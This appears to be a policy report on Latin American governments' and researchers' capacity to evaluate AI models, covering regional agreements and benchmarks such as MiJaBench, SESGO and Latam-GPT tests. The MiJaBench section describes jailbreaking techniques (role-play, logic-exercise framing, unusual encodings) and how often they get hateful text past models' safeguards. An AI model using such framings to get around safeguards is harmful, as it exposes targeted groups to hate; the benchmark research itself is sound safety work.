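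Suppose a recording of a presidential candidate confessing to fraud starts spreading two days before an election. With a playbook, the electoral authority might know whom to call, how quickly to respond and what to say in public. The specialists might help establish whether the recording is synthetic and whether similar ones have appeared in neighbouring countries. Small countries could benefit a lot from this, since few can keep an audio forensics expert on call for every election.

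This kind of monitoring looks at content that is already circulating, while a model evaluation would measure how readily a particular model produces such content. The group could write 200 requests for false voting instructions and send each one to six models, five times in each of four languages (English, Spanish, Portuguese and Guaraní), which would produce 24,000 answers. Another language model could mark most of the answers while the specialists checked a sample. The results would show whether the models' safeguards are weaker in some languages than in others. Governments have not said the group will do this, but it would fall within a broad reading of "produce evidence".

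The group may also have to run tests to know whether its own tools work. Suppose software catches 90% of fake recordings and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. If 50 out of 1,000 recordings are fake, it will flag 45 of them along with about 48 real ones, so more than half of its alarms will be false. An electoral authority that trusted every alarm would accuse innocent people of forgery. To find these error rates before an election, someone has to run the software on recordings whose origin is known, including ones with the region's accents. People who can do that already have some of the skills for testing language models.

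Detection also has limits that better software will not remove. *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* cites Luciana Benotti, a specialist in language models at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, as saying that there is no mathematical way to separate true from false information produced by generative AI. Knowing that a recording is synthetic would not show whether its content is true, because a cloned voice can read out the correct voting hours and a real politician can lie. The group would still need people who know the local facts. Benotti also worries that schools and media outlets that adopt AI tools without careful thought may end up validating disinformation themselves. A group that only watched social networks could miss this, but testing the tools that schools are buying might catch it.

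Whether the group becomes a standing team depends largely on details such as how many specialists join, who chooses them, how long they serve and whether they are paid. Governments do not seem to have made these details public. Unpaid academics could write a playbook in a year, but they are unlikely to keep testing new models alongside their teaching, and representatives of international organisations have other jobs too. There has been no obvious public news of the group's membership or first meeting since June.

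For now the group looks more like an expert committee than a technical team. Its subject, disinformation, is also narrow. Skills in writing test prompts, keeping logs and checking automated scoring would carry over to other evaluations, but knowledge of election rumours would not help judge whether a model's advice on pathogens is dangerous. If governments later wanted dangerous-capability evaluations, they would have to hire different experts and give them secure facilities. The group might still be a sensible place to start, because the topic already has political support and much of the test material would be fairly safe to share between countries.

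### Policies, documents and sovereignty

Gisselle Burbano of UNESCO wants the Roadmap to be "ambitious and operational". In *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, she says she expects it to produce practical tools governments can use to design and evaluate regulatory frameworks and other policies. These tools would evaluate laws and policies rather than AI models. She cares more about how many countries turn their commitments into policies than about how many documents they produce.

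The number of new AI policies is a reasonable standard for a process that has produced many documents, and it makes the missing products look less serious. If three governments had used a draft of the supervision method to write better laws, it would matter little that nobody published the draft. But governments also write AI policies for their own reasons, so a rising count would not prove that the Roadmap caused the increase. The count could also rise without the region gaining a single evaluator. A better measure of evaluation capacity would be how many of the new policies give a public body the power to test AI systems, and how many of those bodies have used that power.

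Federico Lecumberry, a professor of machine learning at the University of the Republic in Uruguay who did not attend the summit, welcomed the focus on disinformation. He called regional agreements fundamental because he regards AI as a geopolitical issue. But he pointed out that the agreement does not include the word "sovereignty", which he understands as using knowledge generated by and for the region.

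The omission is a change from 2024, when ministers called the Roadmap an instrument for strengthening the region's "digital sovereignty" in the *Declaration of Montevideo*. Others still raised the idea in Santo Domingo, at a summit side event for universities and civil society groups. Globethics' *Bringing Latin America's Voice to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that Adriana Baravalle of Universidad Austral argued there that countries without sovereignty over their data and infrastructure remain subordinate in the global digital economy. The participants were preparing a regional position paper for a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva that July.

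Losing the word may have done the region little harm. Ministers used it in 2024, and no public computing study followed. Lecumberry's concern is more important, and it applies to evaluating models as well as building them. A government that cannot test a foreign model has to rely on what the developer or another country's institute tells it. Independent testing would give the region some knowledge of its own and cost far less than training a competing model.

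### Scoring the process on the six components

The ministerial process has not put any of the six components of evaluation capacity in place. It has taken early steps towards two of them, staff and computing power.

| Component | What the process has so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | A planned group of disinformation specialists, but no known evaluators | Planned, in one field |
| Test material | No known test sets; the data standard could help people build them | None |
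| Computing power | Studies and workshops, but no shared machines | Under study |
| Access to models | No known agreement with any developer | None |
| Mandate | The Working Group can monitor the Roadmap, but has no known authority to test models | None for testing |
| Recurring budget | UNESCO and CAF have promised assistance for the Roadmap, with no public figure | None for testing |

UNESCO and CAF tied their offer of technical and financial assistance to the Roadmap and its later revisions, so evaluation would probably have to be added to the Roadmap before either would fund it. The Working Group can update the Roadmap's outputs between summits, so governments could perhaps add a small test to the disinformation group's work without waiting for another declaration. A separate testing programme would be a new initiative, which a summit would have to approve. If governments keep their promise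 to meet annually, the next summit is due by the middle of 2027.

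## What do the other Latin American and Ibero-American agreements add?

Latin American governments also cooperate on AI outside the ministerial process. They have agreed regional digital agendas, known as eLAC, since 2005, and adopted the newest one in São Paulo on 2 December 2026. A month earlier, 20 Ibero-American countries, a group that includes Spain and Portugal, backed an AI alliance in Madrid. Data protection authorities from the Ibero-American countries began a coordinated action on ChatGPT in 2023, and the European Union holds talks with Latin America and the Caribbean on AI and supercomputing. None of these arrangements was designed to test models, but the alliance may have regular funding and the data protection authorities have legal powers, both of which the ministerial process lacks.

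### eLAC's working groups and agendas

eLAC is the oldest of these arrangements and the most regular. Ministers have met every two years since 2018 to set a new agenda. Between conferences a board of seven countries supervises the work, according to ECLAC's *Digital agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean*, and working groups take on specific tasks, each under a coordinating country. ECLAC, the secretariat, supplies studies, statistics and organisational help.

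ECLAC's *Implementation of WSIS Action Lines in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2026) reports that countries have set up four working groups, on AI, the digital economy, connectivity and the Caribbean. The AI group has produced a guide for public agencies that want to use AI. *La Agenda Digital Regional eLAC* (Llinás Vargas, 2026) describes a process of three phases and ten steps, with questions to answer, points at which officials decide whether to continue, and a minimum set of documents to produce. Officials have to define the problem and compare AI with non-AI alternatives.

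That comparison could lead an agency to run a test. For example, a tax office considering a chatbot to replace part of its telephone service could run a small model evaluation by putting the same 200 taxpayer questions to the chatbot and to its own staff, then counting the correct answers from each. The office could also complete the step by copying figures from the seller's brochure, which would give it no independent evidence. The guide is useful in either case, but each agency has to find its own testers.

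eLAC also has a measurement commission. The name resembles that of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, but the commission measures countries. It monitors progress towards the agenda's objectives and helps governments make their digital statistics comparable. If Mexico counted a household as connected when someone there had a mobile phone with data, and Peru counted only fixed lines, the commission would want them to agree on a definition. Countries that test models together have to settle similar questions about prompts and scoring. Survey statisticians would be good at that part of the job, though few of them would know how to run the tests.

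ECLAC's work on regulatory sandboxes comes closer to testing. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a new product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. (The data sandboxes in the Santo Domingo Roadmap are instead meant to protect sensitive records.) For example, a health regulator could let one hospital use a diagnostic chatbot for six months on condition that the hospital reported every error, which would give the regulator real evidence about the system. ECLAC's Regulatory Sandbox Maturity Assessment checks whether a government is ready to run a sandbox, so it is another readiness assessment. But ECLAC reports that it has also helped develop regulatory sandboxes for AI applications. What regulators learn from these would depend on what they require companies to measure.

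ECLAC's *Digital Agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean (eLAC2026)* (2024), which governments adopted for 2024 to 2026, has 38 objectives, none of which covers testing or auditing AI models. The closest is to develop ethical frameworks for AI, including "ensuring model security" and reducing bias, but governments did not specify who would test models for either. Other objectives would help a testing programme indirectly by increasing processing power for AI, expanding AI training and research, and promoting open sharing of software, models and data. Governments set no budget for the working groups.

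The rules would allow a regional testing project, because the board can approve new working groups and these groups may run regional projects. If five countries wanted to write a shared set of test questions, they could ask the board for a working group without waiting two years for the next ministerial conference. They would have to pay for the project themselves or find a sponsor.

In São Paulo, 24 countries approved the successor agenda, eLAC2028, and Brazil took over the presidency, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026). 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026) reports that the agenda has 36 objectives but describes them only in general terms, as improving the conditions for AI infrastructure and responding to the economic and social changes that AI brings. It is too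 early to say whether any of them covers testing, auditing or supervision. Sociedad Noticias' *CEPAL reunirá a países de América Latina y el Caribe en Brasil* (2026), published before the conference, listed AI governance as one of its eight themes, so ministers had an occasion to discuss it.

ECLAC's own priority was economic. Its position paper for the conference argued that wider internet access is no longer enough and that the region's economies need to develop and keep their own technological capabilities. An October report by ECLAC and CENIA, Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence, had made a similar case, according to ABC Color's *Cepal dice que la región debe "avanzar en apropiación" de la IA* (2026).

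Even so, ECLAC's idea of digital sovereignty provides a good argument for evaluation. Llinás Vargas, who directs ECLAC's work on productive development, told the news agency EFE in São Paulo that sovereignty means being able to make informed technology purchases and avoid dependence on suppliers, 24 Horas reports. He wants countries to use several suppliers. A ministry choosing between three chatbots needs more than the sellers' claims to make an informed purchase, and one good test in Spanish could serve buyers in more than a dozen countries. This argument may persuade a finance minister more easily than the risk of a model helping to write malware, because the savings would show up in the next contract.

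At the conference, ECLAC also presented a study of the current state of high-performance computing in Latin America and opportunities for cooperation. Its subject is much the same as that of the computing study in the Montevideo Roadmap, though the two may be unconnected. Governments that want to share machines can now start from ECLAC's regional study, and Brazil, which has most of the region's supercomputing power, will lead eLAC while they consider it.

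### Why the Latin American AI Index does not test AI

The Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index is the region's best-known AI measurement and the source of the supercomputing figures for Brazil, Argentina and Mexico. CENIA leads it and ECLAC (CEPAL in Spanish) publishes it. CEPAL's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025. Executive Summary* (2025) is the third edition, after those of 2023 and 2024, and covers 19 countries.

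The index has three dimensions: enabling factors, such as infrastructure; research, development and adoption; and governance. CEPAL then sorts the countries into pioneers, adopters and explorers, according to how mature their AI ecosystems are. Llinás Vargas describes the index as measuring how prepared countries are for AI.

Its 2025 edition found that Latin America and the Caribbean account for 14% of visits to AI tools worldwide but attract only 1.12% of global investment in AI, according to ABC Color's *Avance de la IA impulsa debate sobre soberanía digital durante la Asamblea* (2026). The region therefore uses a lot of AI that others have built. This is a reason to test those tools, but the figures do not measure whether visitors got correct answers.

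Ranking countries is different from evaluating models. Suppose people in Chile and Honduras use the same chatbot, and it gives both the same wrong answer about dengue. The two countries will still have different scores on the index. If the developer then releases a new version that gets dengue right but invents legal rulings, the risks to users in both countries change immediately, while both scores stay the same.

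Governments nevertheless use the index to measure their progress on AI. Most of the regional targets ECLAC lists for 2026 concern connections, skills and online services. The only one specifically about AI is to raise the number of pioneer countries from three to six. A country could become a pioneer by training more researchers, buying more computers and passing a national strategy, and still be unable to test an AI model. CENIA and ECLAC could encourage testing at little expense by adding an indicator for it to the index, such as whether a public body had tested an AI system in the past year and published the results.

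### The Ibero-American AI Alliance

Ministers from the Ibero-American countries agreed on a declaration of principles and an Ibero-American Artificial Intelligence Alliance in Madrid on 3 November 2026, on the eve of a summit of their heads of state and government. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, called both "political artefacts" that would help the countries converge, according to La Prensa's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026).

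The Alliance works on data, language models and computing. Press accounts do not mention model evaluation as part of any of the three, but each could supply something evaluators need.

The first line is a shared data space. Europa Press' *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026) explains that the space will be federated rather than a single regional database, so each country keeps its own data and decides what to share and on what terms. This could work well for testing. For example, three health ministries could each install the same open-weight model, run it on their own patient records and send the others only the scores.

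The countries would still need to agree on how to combine the results. Suppose the model is right in 820 of 1,000 cases in Chile, 300 of 400 in Peru and 120 of 200 in Uruguay. Pooling all the cases gives an accuracy of 77.5% (1,240 of 1,600). Averaging the national rates of 82%, 75% and 60%, so that each country counts equally, gives about 72%. A ministry in Uruguay would care most about its own 60%, which neither figure shows. The countries would also have to check that their doctors had labelled the cases in the same way, or the national differences might have little to do with the model.

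The second line is language models, where the countries want AI systems to better handle Spanish, Portuguese, other official languages and Indigenous languages. They plan a common technical base that each country can adapt, and intend to draw on existing projects, including Spain's ALIA, Portugal's AMALIA, Brazil's SoberanIA and the Chilean-led Latam-GPT. Like the Cartagena clause on models in Spanish and Portuguese, this work will need benchmarks, which could also be used to test foreign models. For example, if Colombia tuned the common base for legal questions, its engineers would want to compare the original and tuned versions on the same legal questions, and check that the tuned version had not become worse at other tasks.

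The third line covers computing. The countries would list the machines they already have, match them with projects that need them and find ways to collaborate, without necessarily building anything new. Even this would be enough for most tests of open-weight models. But evaluators need machines soon after a new release, and they may not get them in time because a research team training a model could occupy one for weeks. A reserved share would serve evaluators better.

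None of the three lines would give the countries early access to closed models or a mandate to act on bad results. The accompanying declaration has thirteen priorities, and ministers committed to safety by design and to preventing fraud, impersonation and malicious uses of AI. Tests could serve these aims, for example by measuring how readily a model writes a convincing bank scam in Portuguese. Europa Press also quotes an ambition to understand the criteria that govern how the technologies countries use operate. Testing is one of the few ways to do that for closed foreign models.

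### Who would pay for the Alliance, and who has joined?

Each country that joins must make a public contribution, in money or in kind, depending on its circumstances. ABC Color's *Iberoamérica crea una alianza para impulsar una inteligencia artificial propia* (2026), also an EFE report, describes voluntary contributions of up to 500,000 euros a year, presumably per country. If so, 20 countries paying the maximum would raise 10 million euros a year, but the total will probably be far lower because countries can give less or contribute computer time and staff instead.

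Even one full contribution would pay for a lot of testing. If an evaluator cost 60,000 euros a year including overheads, five would cost 300,000, leaving 200,000 for computing and for paying doctors, lawyers and native speakers to write questions. A team of this size could maintain a good benchmark in Spanish and Portuguese and run it on each important new model, though it could not do much dangerous-capability work. Contributions in kind would also suit some of the work, because a university can lend a linguist or a server more easily than a government can transfer cash abroad. But a team that depended entirely on borrowed staff could lose them whenever their employers needed them back.

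The annual figure is the closest thing to a recurring budget in any of these agreements. But the countries have to divide the money between three lines that already have their own supporters, and they would have to agree to give evaluation a share. Because the Alliance's common governance rules will regulate the contributions, they could matter more to a testing programme than the declaration does.

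Membership of the Alliance is also less certain than the headlines suggest. ABC Color reports that 20 countries launched it while Argentina and Paraguay stayed out. La Prensa says the two "dissociated" themselves from the ministers' agreements, and that the heads of government still had to ratify the Alliance before countries could begin to join. The 20 had therefore agreed to create it, but none had formally joined. The summit took place on 4 and 5 November, but Europa Press's 12 November report still describes it as a future event, so the report does not show whether the leaders adopted the text.

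Argentina's absence fits its government's dislike of AI regulation, although the Alliance is mainly about building things and lets each country follow its own laws. Paraguay's absence could be the greater loss for testing in Guaraní, because it has more Guaraní speakers than any other country and a benchmark would need people who can write natural questions and recognise bad answers. Researchers could still work informally with Paraguayan universities, or with speakers in Bolivia, Brazil and Argentina.

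Spain and Portugal could partly make up for what the others lack. Both take part in the International Network through the EU's seat, so the Alliance connects Latin American governments with two countries that have at least an indirect role in joint testing. Spain and Portugal could pass on methods and training, but sharing unpublished test questions or results would depend on what the Network's members and the developers allow.

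### Joint supervision of ChatGPT

At the same Madrid meeting, ministers endorsed data protection standards from the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, which brings together the countries' data protection authorities. In 2023 the Network had begun a coordinated action on ChatGPT. Unlike the cooperation in eLAC or the Alliance, this involved authorities supervising a particular AI product already in use in their countries.

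The Network's legal force comes from national law. Europa Press describes its standards as non-binding guidance, and the Network cannot fine a company or order it to do anything under them. A national authority can usually demand information about how a company handles personal data, and order it to correct or stop unlawful uses, if national law grants those powers. If the authorities of Colombia, Peru and Uruguay agreed on one list of questions for a developer, each would send it under its own law, and the developer could face a penalty in each country for refusing to answer. In a country with a weak law or no authority, the same list would only be a request. Enforcement may also be hard in any country where the company has no office or assets.

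Coordination still saves work because small authorities can share the cost of a technical expert. A company that gives different answers to different regulators also risks being caught. Of the six components, coordinated action comes closest to pooling a mandate, because each country keeps its own powers but they all use them at the same time and for the same purpose.

Those powers cover only personal data. An authority can ask whether a company had a legal basis for training on people's posts, or how someone can have false information about themselves removed. It would have trouble using the same law to delay a model that gives good advice on making pathogens, because that danger is unrelated to privacy. A company's written answer, however detailed, also doesn't count as a model evaluation.

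Some data protection questions do require testing. Many data protection laws require personal information to be accurate, and chatbots sometimes invent facts about real people. Authorities in ten countries could each choose 50 local public figures, ask a chatbot five times for a short biography of each, and check the resulting 2,500 texts for false claims about crimes or illnesses. This would show whether the chatbot makes more mistakes about people from smaller countries. The authorities would need no special access because the chatbot is open to the public. Companies would find the results much harder to dismiss than a general complaint about accuracy.

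### Talks with the European Union

The EU-LAC Digital Alliance is a voluntary partnership that the EU, its member states and 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries formed in 2023. Argentina and Paraguay were among the original members, and Belize, Guyana and Grenada joined in 2024. After AI meetings in Cartagena, Montevideo and Santiago, participants collected their proposals in the Alliance's non-binding *Operational takeaways on AI* (2024).

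Many of the proposals concern supercomputing. Participants wanted an AI and supercomputing network linking the two regions, with a yearly school for young researchers, exchanges, and visits to European centres. They cited LUMI, a supercomputer shared by a consortium of ten European countries, as one model. Latin American governments could learn from it how to divide costs and computing time.

Two other proposals bear more directly on evaluation. One is to cooperate on regulatory sandboxes and "testbeds for AI systems", but the activities under that heading are all workshops, training and support for sandboxes. The other is to exchange experience on setting up market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether products on sale comply with the law. Nine Latin American and Caribbean countries, among them Brazil, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay, expressed interest in the group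 of activities that includes these exchanges. Such an authority could order tests and act on the results, a role that the other agreements mostly leave out. According to ECLAC, the partnership continued in 2025 with policy forums in Jamaica, Brazil and Guatemala.

### Could one agreement supply what another lacks?

The table sets the three agreements between governments against the six components of evaluation capacity.

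| Component | eLAC2026 | Ibero-American AI Alliance | EU-LAC Digital Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | ECLAC secretariat and national delegates; no known testers | Countries could lend staff in kind | Training and exchanges proposed |
| Test material | No known test sets | Federated data could supply some | Language datasets proposed, for building models |
| Computing power | An objective to expand it | Sharing of existing machines planned | Supercomputing network proposed |
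| Access to models | No known agreement | No known agreement with developers | No known agreement |
| Mandate | None for testing | None known for testing | Exchanges on market surveillance proposed |
| Recurring budget | None set for working groups | Contributions of up to 500,000 euros a year reported | No sum in the 2024 proposals |

The most promising combination is probably an eLAC working group with funding and computing power from the Ibero-American Alliance. eLAC would provide a secretariat and a regular calendar, and the Alliance's data and computing lines would provide much of what the group needed for a first benchmark. The main obstacle is that the two have different members. English-speaking Caribbean countries can take part in eLAC but do not belong to the Ibero-American community, and Argentina and Paraguay have distanced themselves from the Alliance. Countries that pay may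 object to testing on behalf of those that don't. To address this, they could publish harmless test questions and results for everyone but give only contributors a say in what to test next.

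## What tests of AI models have Latin American researchers built?

University researchers in Latin America have gone further than their governments by writing test questions, running AI models on them and publishing the scores. The most substantial safety test is MiJaBench, from the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil. It measures whether models refuse hateful requests equally well whichever group the request targets. A Colombian-led team has tested models for Latin American stereotypes in Spanish, and a team mostly from Spain, with partners in Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay, runs a public ranking of models. The region has produced its own language model, Latam-GPT, but nobody seems to have published a systematic test of its safety.

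### MiJaBench and the groups that models fail to protect

MiJaBench (Minority Jailbreaking Benchmark) is a set of 43,961 prompts designed to make a model write hateful text about a particular group. Jailbreaking means wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. Earlier safety benchmarks usually put all such requests into one category, such as "identity hate", and gave a single score, so a model could score decently while protecting some groups well and others badly. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) therefore scored each group separately in *Safety Is Not Universal*.

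Each prompt combines a hateful statement, a story setting and a jailbreaking technique. The team drew about 2,000 statements per group from two existing research collections, one in English and one in Portuguese. They did not translate the English statements because prejudice depends on culture, and some American racist tropes mean nothing in Brazil. The settings came from 21 categories, such as history and mythology. The four techniques include asking the model to play a character and presenting a hateful claim as an exercise in logic. A large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, then rewrote each combination as a single request. The team removed 39 prompts in which Qwen3-235B got stuck repeating itself.

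The English half has 25,981 prompts about 13 groups, and the Portuguese half has 17,980 about nine. Together they cover 16 groups, six of which appear in both halves: Black, Jewish, Muslim and Indigenous people, women, and LGBTQIA+ people. Only the Portuguese half includes immigrants and older people. It treats disabled people as one group, while the English half separates mental and physical disability. The groups found only in the English half also include Mexican, Latino and Chinese people.

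Brito and colleagues ran every prompt on 14 models. Twelve were open-weight models of various sizes from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and the other two were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. This produced 615,454 responses, too many for people to read, so three language models judged whether each one was harmful, and the majority decided. A response that provided what the prompt asked for counted as harmful even if it included a warning. Three human experts labelled a sample of 2,112 responses, and the majority verdict of the three models matched theirs 90.5% of the time.

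An error rate of almost 10% is high for a safety test, but it distorts comparisons between groups less than one might expect. Suppose a model refuses 40% of requests about one group and 20% about another, and the judges misclassify 10% of refusals and 10% of harmful answers. The measured rates would be 42% and 26%, so the gap would shrink from 20 points to 16. The judges could create a false gap only if their error rates differed between groups. They might, for instance, be less likely to recognise contempt for disabled people, and an overall agreement rate cannot rule this out.

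### A worked comparison

The benchmark's main measure is the defence rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses. Within a single model, this rate varied by up to 42 percentage points between groups.

Given 2,000 English prompts per group, Qwen3-32B refused 31% of those targeting Black people, 8% of those targeting people with physical disabilities and 7% of those targeting people with mental disabilities. Brito and colleagues applied the same four techniques to every group. They also resampled their results 1,000 times and found a margin of error of at most about 2.5 points either way, so the 23-point gap between the rates for race and physical disability is very unlikely to be due to chance.

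The differences between groups could also come from the prompts, because each group has its own set of 2,000 hateful statements. If the statements about disability are milder or more indirect than those about race, they may be harder for a model to recognise as hateful. Brito and colleagues give individual examples in which changing only the group changes the response, but a larger test would be more convincing. It could use a few hundred statements that make sense for several groups, with only the group changed.

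Larger models refused more prompts, but less evenly across groups. The smallest Qwen model refused 2% of the English prompts and the 32B model refused 16%, while the standard deviation between groups rose from 0.4 points to 6.2. Some of that rise is expected, since a model that refuses almost nothing has to treat every group about the same. But the standard deviation also grew relative to the average refusal rate, from about a fifth of it to nearly two-fifths. How developers train a model seems to matter more than its size, since the tiny Llama-3.2-1B refused 36% of prompts with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

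The ranking of groups was similar in Portuguese, but the gaps were smaller. Averaged over the models, the defence rate for Black people was 12.3 points above the mean in English and 4.9 points above it in Portuguese. For disabled people it was 8.1 points below the mean in English and 4.1 below in Portuguese. Brito and colleagues suspect that developers have mostly trained their models on American debates about discrimination, and that these debates affect the models less in other languages. They acknowledge that the English and Portuguese halves use different source collections and lists of groups, which makes comparisons between the languages less reliable than those within each one.

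Defence rates depended heavily on which jailbreaking techniques the testers chose. Models refused about 39% of English prompts that disguised the request with an unusual format or encoding, but only 7% of those that framed it as a logical exercise. Qwen3-32B's 16% defence rate applies only to jailbreaking prompts, and the model probably refuses a much higher share of ordinary hateful requests.

The team also used its results to retrain Llama-3.2-1B to prefer refusals over harmful answers. Each training example paired a harmful answer with a refusal that Gemini wrote for the same prompt. The team left out every prompt about Native Americans, but the model's refusal rate on those prompts still rose from 32% to 73%, so what it had learned about other groups carried over.

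MiJaBench has no harmless prompts for comparison, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. That weakens both this result and the rest of the benchmark. The retrained model might now also refuse to help a student with an essay on Native American history. A few hundred harmless questions about the same groups would show whether it does, and would take little work to write.

### SESGO and stereotypes in Spanish

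MiJaBench measures how models respond to people who want hateful text. *SESGO* (Robles, Bernal and colleagues, 2025), named after the Spanish word for "bias", measures whether models reproduce prejudice when nobody asks them to. A team from the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, the company Quantil and New York University wrote its 4,156 Spanish prompts, which cover racism, gender, social class and xenophobia.

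Each prompt describes a situation involving two people and asks a question with three possible answers. For example, a Colombian and a Venezuelan are both in a shop when a phone goes missing, and the model has to say who took it. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information. Another version adds a fact that settles the question, and the model has to name the right person even when this goes against the stereotype. The prompts also include positive questions, such as who returned the phone, because otherwise a model that always picks the Venezuelan, whatever the question, would look prejudiced.

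SESGO adapts 1,642 prompts from an American benchmark called BBQ and adds 2,514 new ones that draw on Latin American sayings and social media posts. All 1,344 xenophobia prompts are new. BBQ's dealt with stereotypes that matter less in the region, while SESGO's cover things that people in Colombia or Peru say about Venezuelan migrants. On questions that didn't give enough information to answer, all six models tested scored worst on xenophobia, a result that a test translated from English would have missed.

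Robles and colleagues summarise each model's results with a bias score:

bias score = ± √[(1 − accuracy)² + (T − O)²]

T is the share of answers that are wrong in a way that harms the marginalised group, and O is the share that are wrong in a way that harms the other group. A perfect model scores zero. The score is positive when wrong answers harm the marginalised group more often, and negative when they harm the other group more often.

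For example, when the American questions without enough information were asked in English, Llama 3.1 Instruct, a small open-weight model, answered 64.8% correctly, and T − O was 0.113. Its bias score was therefore √(0.352² + 0.113²), or about 0.37. On the Spanish translations of the same questions, it answered 44.9% correctly, T − O was 0.158, and the score rose to 0.57.

Most of that increase comes from lower accuracy. Answers that fit the stereotype rose from about 23% of the total in English to 35% in Spanish, which harms Spanish speakers. But the model guessed more often in Spanish, and around two-thirds of its wrong answers fit the stereotype in both languages. Developers might therefore fix much of the problem by teaching the model to admit uncertainty in Spanish.

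GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly better in Spanish than in English on these questions. When the text did contain the answer, all six models had worse bias scores in English. The results therefore don't show that models are generally more biased in Spanish.

SESGO is easier to score than MiJaBench because its answers are multiple choice and don't need a language model to judge them. But few people ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, and a model that correctly picks "not enough information" on the test might still write a short story in which every thief is a migrant.

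### What La Leaderboard and exam benchmarks measure

La Leaderboard is a public website that ranks models on many benchmarks at once. Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues (2025), in *La Leaderboard*, describe a version with 66 datasets: 22 in Spanish, 18 in Catalan, 17 in Basque and nine in Galician. Thirteen research groups donated most of them, and the Argentine researcher Luciana Benotti was among those who led the donations.

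The site accepts open-weight models from anyone, and the team had published results for 50. To make tests comparable, they adjust the scores for guessing. On a test with four options per question, random guessing gets 25%, so a model that is right 70% of the time scores (70 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 60%. Of the leading models, a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B did best in Spanish, with an average of 64.1. Salamandra-7B, which a Spanish group designed for these languages, scored 52.2.

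The tests needed fairly little computing power. Running them on all 50 models took about 661 hours, or four weeks of continuous running, on two high-end GPUs at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center.

La Leaderboard contains little from Latin America. Grandury and colleagues estimate that less than a quarter of its Spanish datasets come from the region, which would be at most five of the leaderboard's 66 datasets. Its scores can therefore overstate how well models work for Latin American users. In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered 88.0% of Spanish-language questions about the culture of Spain but only 81.5% of those about Latin America.

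La Leaderboard mostly measures whether models can read, reason and answer questions, though it also includes tests for stereotypes in Spanish and Catalan. Many Brazilian benchmarks also mostly measure these abilities, using questions from national exams. ENEM and BLUEX use university entrance exams, OAB-Bench uses the bar exam, and HealthQA-BR covers medicine and other health professions. A public leaderboard ranks open models on tests in Portuguese.

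Exams make good benchmarks because experts have already written the questions and agreed on the answers, and the questions cover Brazilian law and health care. New exams also provide new questions. If a model finished training in June, the exam that students sit in November cannot have been in its training data. A model that scores 90% on old exams and 75% on the new one has probably memorised some of the old questions, unless the new exam was harder.

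But a safety test has to measure what a model does with its knowledge, which a capability test doesn't show. Two models could both score 85% on the bar exam, yet one might refuse to draft a fake court summons meant to frighten a tenant while the other writes a convincing one. A higher score may even mean more danger, since a model that knows more law or medicine can do more harm if its safeguards fail. Safety testers still need capability tests, partly to check that a model that gives no dangerous help has working safeguards and doesn't just lack the knowledge.

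### Latam-GPT, a regional model without a published safety test

Latam-GPT is the region's most prominent shared AI project. CENIA, the Chilean centre behind the Latin American AI Index, coordinates it and presented it in February 2026. The project involves 15 countries and more than 200 collaborators, according to Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*. CAF and Amazon Web Services helped pay for it. According to De Santos Pascual's *What is Latam-GPT* (2026), the aim was to give Latin America its own model in a field that American companies dominate, and to reduce bias.

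The developers further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, on text from 20 countries. This text came to about 297 billion tokens (words or parts of words), according to the model card on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. They then trained it on examples of following instructions and holding a conversation. The model supports Spanish, Portuguese and English. The Universidad de Tarapacá in northern Chile hosts computing for the project, and the model also runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In October 2026 Microsoft agreed to provide US$250,000 in Azure credits until February 2027, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026).

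CENIA released Latam-GPT's weights on 1 June 2026 without any test results. The machine-learning researcher Vladimir Araujo then tested the model in Spanish, comparing it with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which was built from the same base model, and with two smaller, newer models. The table shows the main results from *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* (Araujo, 2026).

| Test (% correct) | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
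|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO: Latin American culture, 104,847 questions | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque: Latin American culture, 500 questions | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX: academic subjects | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM: school mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

The regional training seems to have added some local knowledge, but not much. Latam-GPT beat its Llama relative by 1.9 points on CHOCLO, a test so large that the lead is unlikely to be chance. Its 2.6-point lead on Trueque could easily be chance, because 500 questions give a margin of error of about four points. Latam-GPT did much worse than its relative on academic subjects and mathematics. Araujo suspects that the regional training erased some of Llama's knowledge, but testing this would require an intermediate version that CENIA has not released.

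CENIA's project produced both CHOCLO and the model. If the developers wrote some of CHOCLO's questions from the same documents they used for training, the model's small lead may partly reflect text it has already seen. CENIA could check this by searching the training data for the questions and their sources. Araujo also relied on one language model to mark the cultural answers, so it would be worth comparing a sample of its marks with human ones.

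None of these tests is about safety. By June 2026 nobody had published systematic safety tests, red-teaming results or dangerous-capability evaluations of Latam-GPT, and there is no obvious sign of any since. According to the model card, a technical report will detail the evaluation methods, and in the meantime whoever builds the model into a product is responsible for evaluation and content filters.

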